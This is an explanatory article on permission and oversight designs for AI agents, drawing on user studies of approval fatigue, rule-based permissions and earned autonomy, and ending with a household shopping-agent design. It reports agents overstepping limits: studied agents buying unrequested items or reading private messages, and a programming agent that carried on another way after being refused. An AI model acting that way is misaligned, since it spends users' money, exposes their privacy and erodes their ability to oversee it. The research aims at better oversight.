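To make reversal easier, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But an agent still needs the user's permission before it reads a password, because nobody can undo a leak. Similarly, a shopping agent can empty a cart it has filled, but it can't take back a home address it has given to a seller.

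### An experiment with user-written rules

Standing rules seem to offer both control and fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them in August on 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

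One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and asked about the rest, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | User's own rules |
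|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked the fewest unwanted actions. The difference from approving every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the AI reviewer did not. Including setup time, the rules did not reliably save time over approving every action, though they might in a longer trial because people set them only once.

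People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. People who strongly objected to a category could have avoided the prompts by choosing "never", which may explain part of this difference. But it can't explain why the rules blocked less overall, because the overall figure includes everything "never" stopped.

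Some approvals may have been sensible, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and a traveller might be glad to be offered $12 travel insurance. But when asked, participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

The categories were also very broad. A rule that allowed all spending would cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. Yan suggests that software could use repeated decisions to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person, and show users which actions a rule would cover before they choose it.

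Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a company can't use that feeling to judge whether its permission system works.

### Trust or habit?

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another described being too close to a deadline to read anything.

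Users are not careless about every request. In the survey, 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

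The argument for earned autonomy is that an agent with a good record should need less supervision. One example is Visa's idea of an agent that offers to stop checking with the user after a thousand approvals. Anthropic's users seem to behave this way. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that they still pay attention, but by watching the work instead of approving each step.

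The pattern could also arise because people who had bad experiences stopped using Claude Code before they reached 750 sessions. A programmer has time to interrupt an agent that works for 40 minutes, but a purchase may take seconds.

The main objection to earned autonomy is that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than trust. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that a system shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as enough evidence of what someone wants in future. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 purchases wrong, and its user catches 13.6% of the mistakes, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. The user would refuse about 3 purchases and approve the rest. An agent that made only 3 mistakes, all caught by its user, would have the same record.

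The agent could get better evidence by asking the user about a random sample of purchases after delivery. It could also occasionally put a deliberate mistake in the cart to measure how often the user catches such mistakes, and correct any the user misses before any payment goes through. Users should agree to these tests in advance.

### A household shopping agent

Suppose a family whose child is allergic to peanuts wants an agent to handle about 40 purchases a week. The design below adapts a pattern from *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about everything else. The limits are invented, and a real family would set its own.

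| Decision | Purchases |
|---|---|
| Never buy | Food that contains peanuts, medicines, gift cards, subscriptions that renew automatically, anything over $200 |
| Buy unasked | Products the family has bought at least six times, in the usual quantity and from the usual shop, at no more than 10% above the usual price, up to $10 an item and $180 a week |
| Confirm | Everything else, including new products, substitutes, gifts and unusual quantities |

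Suppose 35 of the 40 items are regular ones that cost $4 each, and the agent is right about 98% of them. Even if the family can't return them and reads every prompt carefully, the agent needs to be only 87.5% sure to buy one without asking. Asking about all 35 would take $17.50 worth of the family's time and prevent at most $2.80 in expected losses. The calculation deliberately assumes careful users so that the agent doesn't gain freedom when the family stops reading its messages.

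The agent asks about the other five items in one message on Thursday afternoon, with the regular items listed underneath. For each of the five, it shows the price, what is unusual, whether the family can return the item and which request led to it. An order for 72 eggs would appear among these questions because of the quantity, with no request beside it. If nobody has replied by 8 p.m., when the shop takes the order, the agent orders only the regular items.

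Software outside the agent enforces the limits. The payment token can cap the total and restrict the shops, but the payment network doesn't receive ingredient lists, so a separate program has to check the cart for peanuts. If an item has no ingredient list, the program removes it. The peanut ban must also cover every shop the agent can use. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a programming agent. The agent then carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

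A product moves to the unasked list only after someone has approved it six times and a family member has said, after at least two deliveries, that it was what they wanted. One wrong purchase moves it back to the "confirm" list. The family can change any rule immediately, and the permissions expire after six months unless someone renews them.

The design can still fail when the family's routine changes. If they go on holiday, the usual groceries still meet every condition, and the agent could waste up to $140 on food nobody is home to eat. The agent should treat this as one $140 decision rather than 35 small ones. Asking costs $0.50, so it should ask whether they will be home whenever the chance that they are away is above about 0.4%, and order nothing until someone answers.
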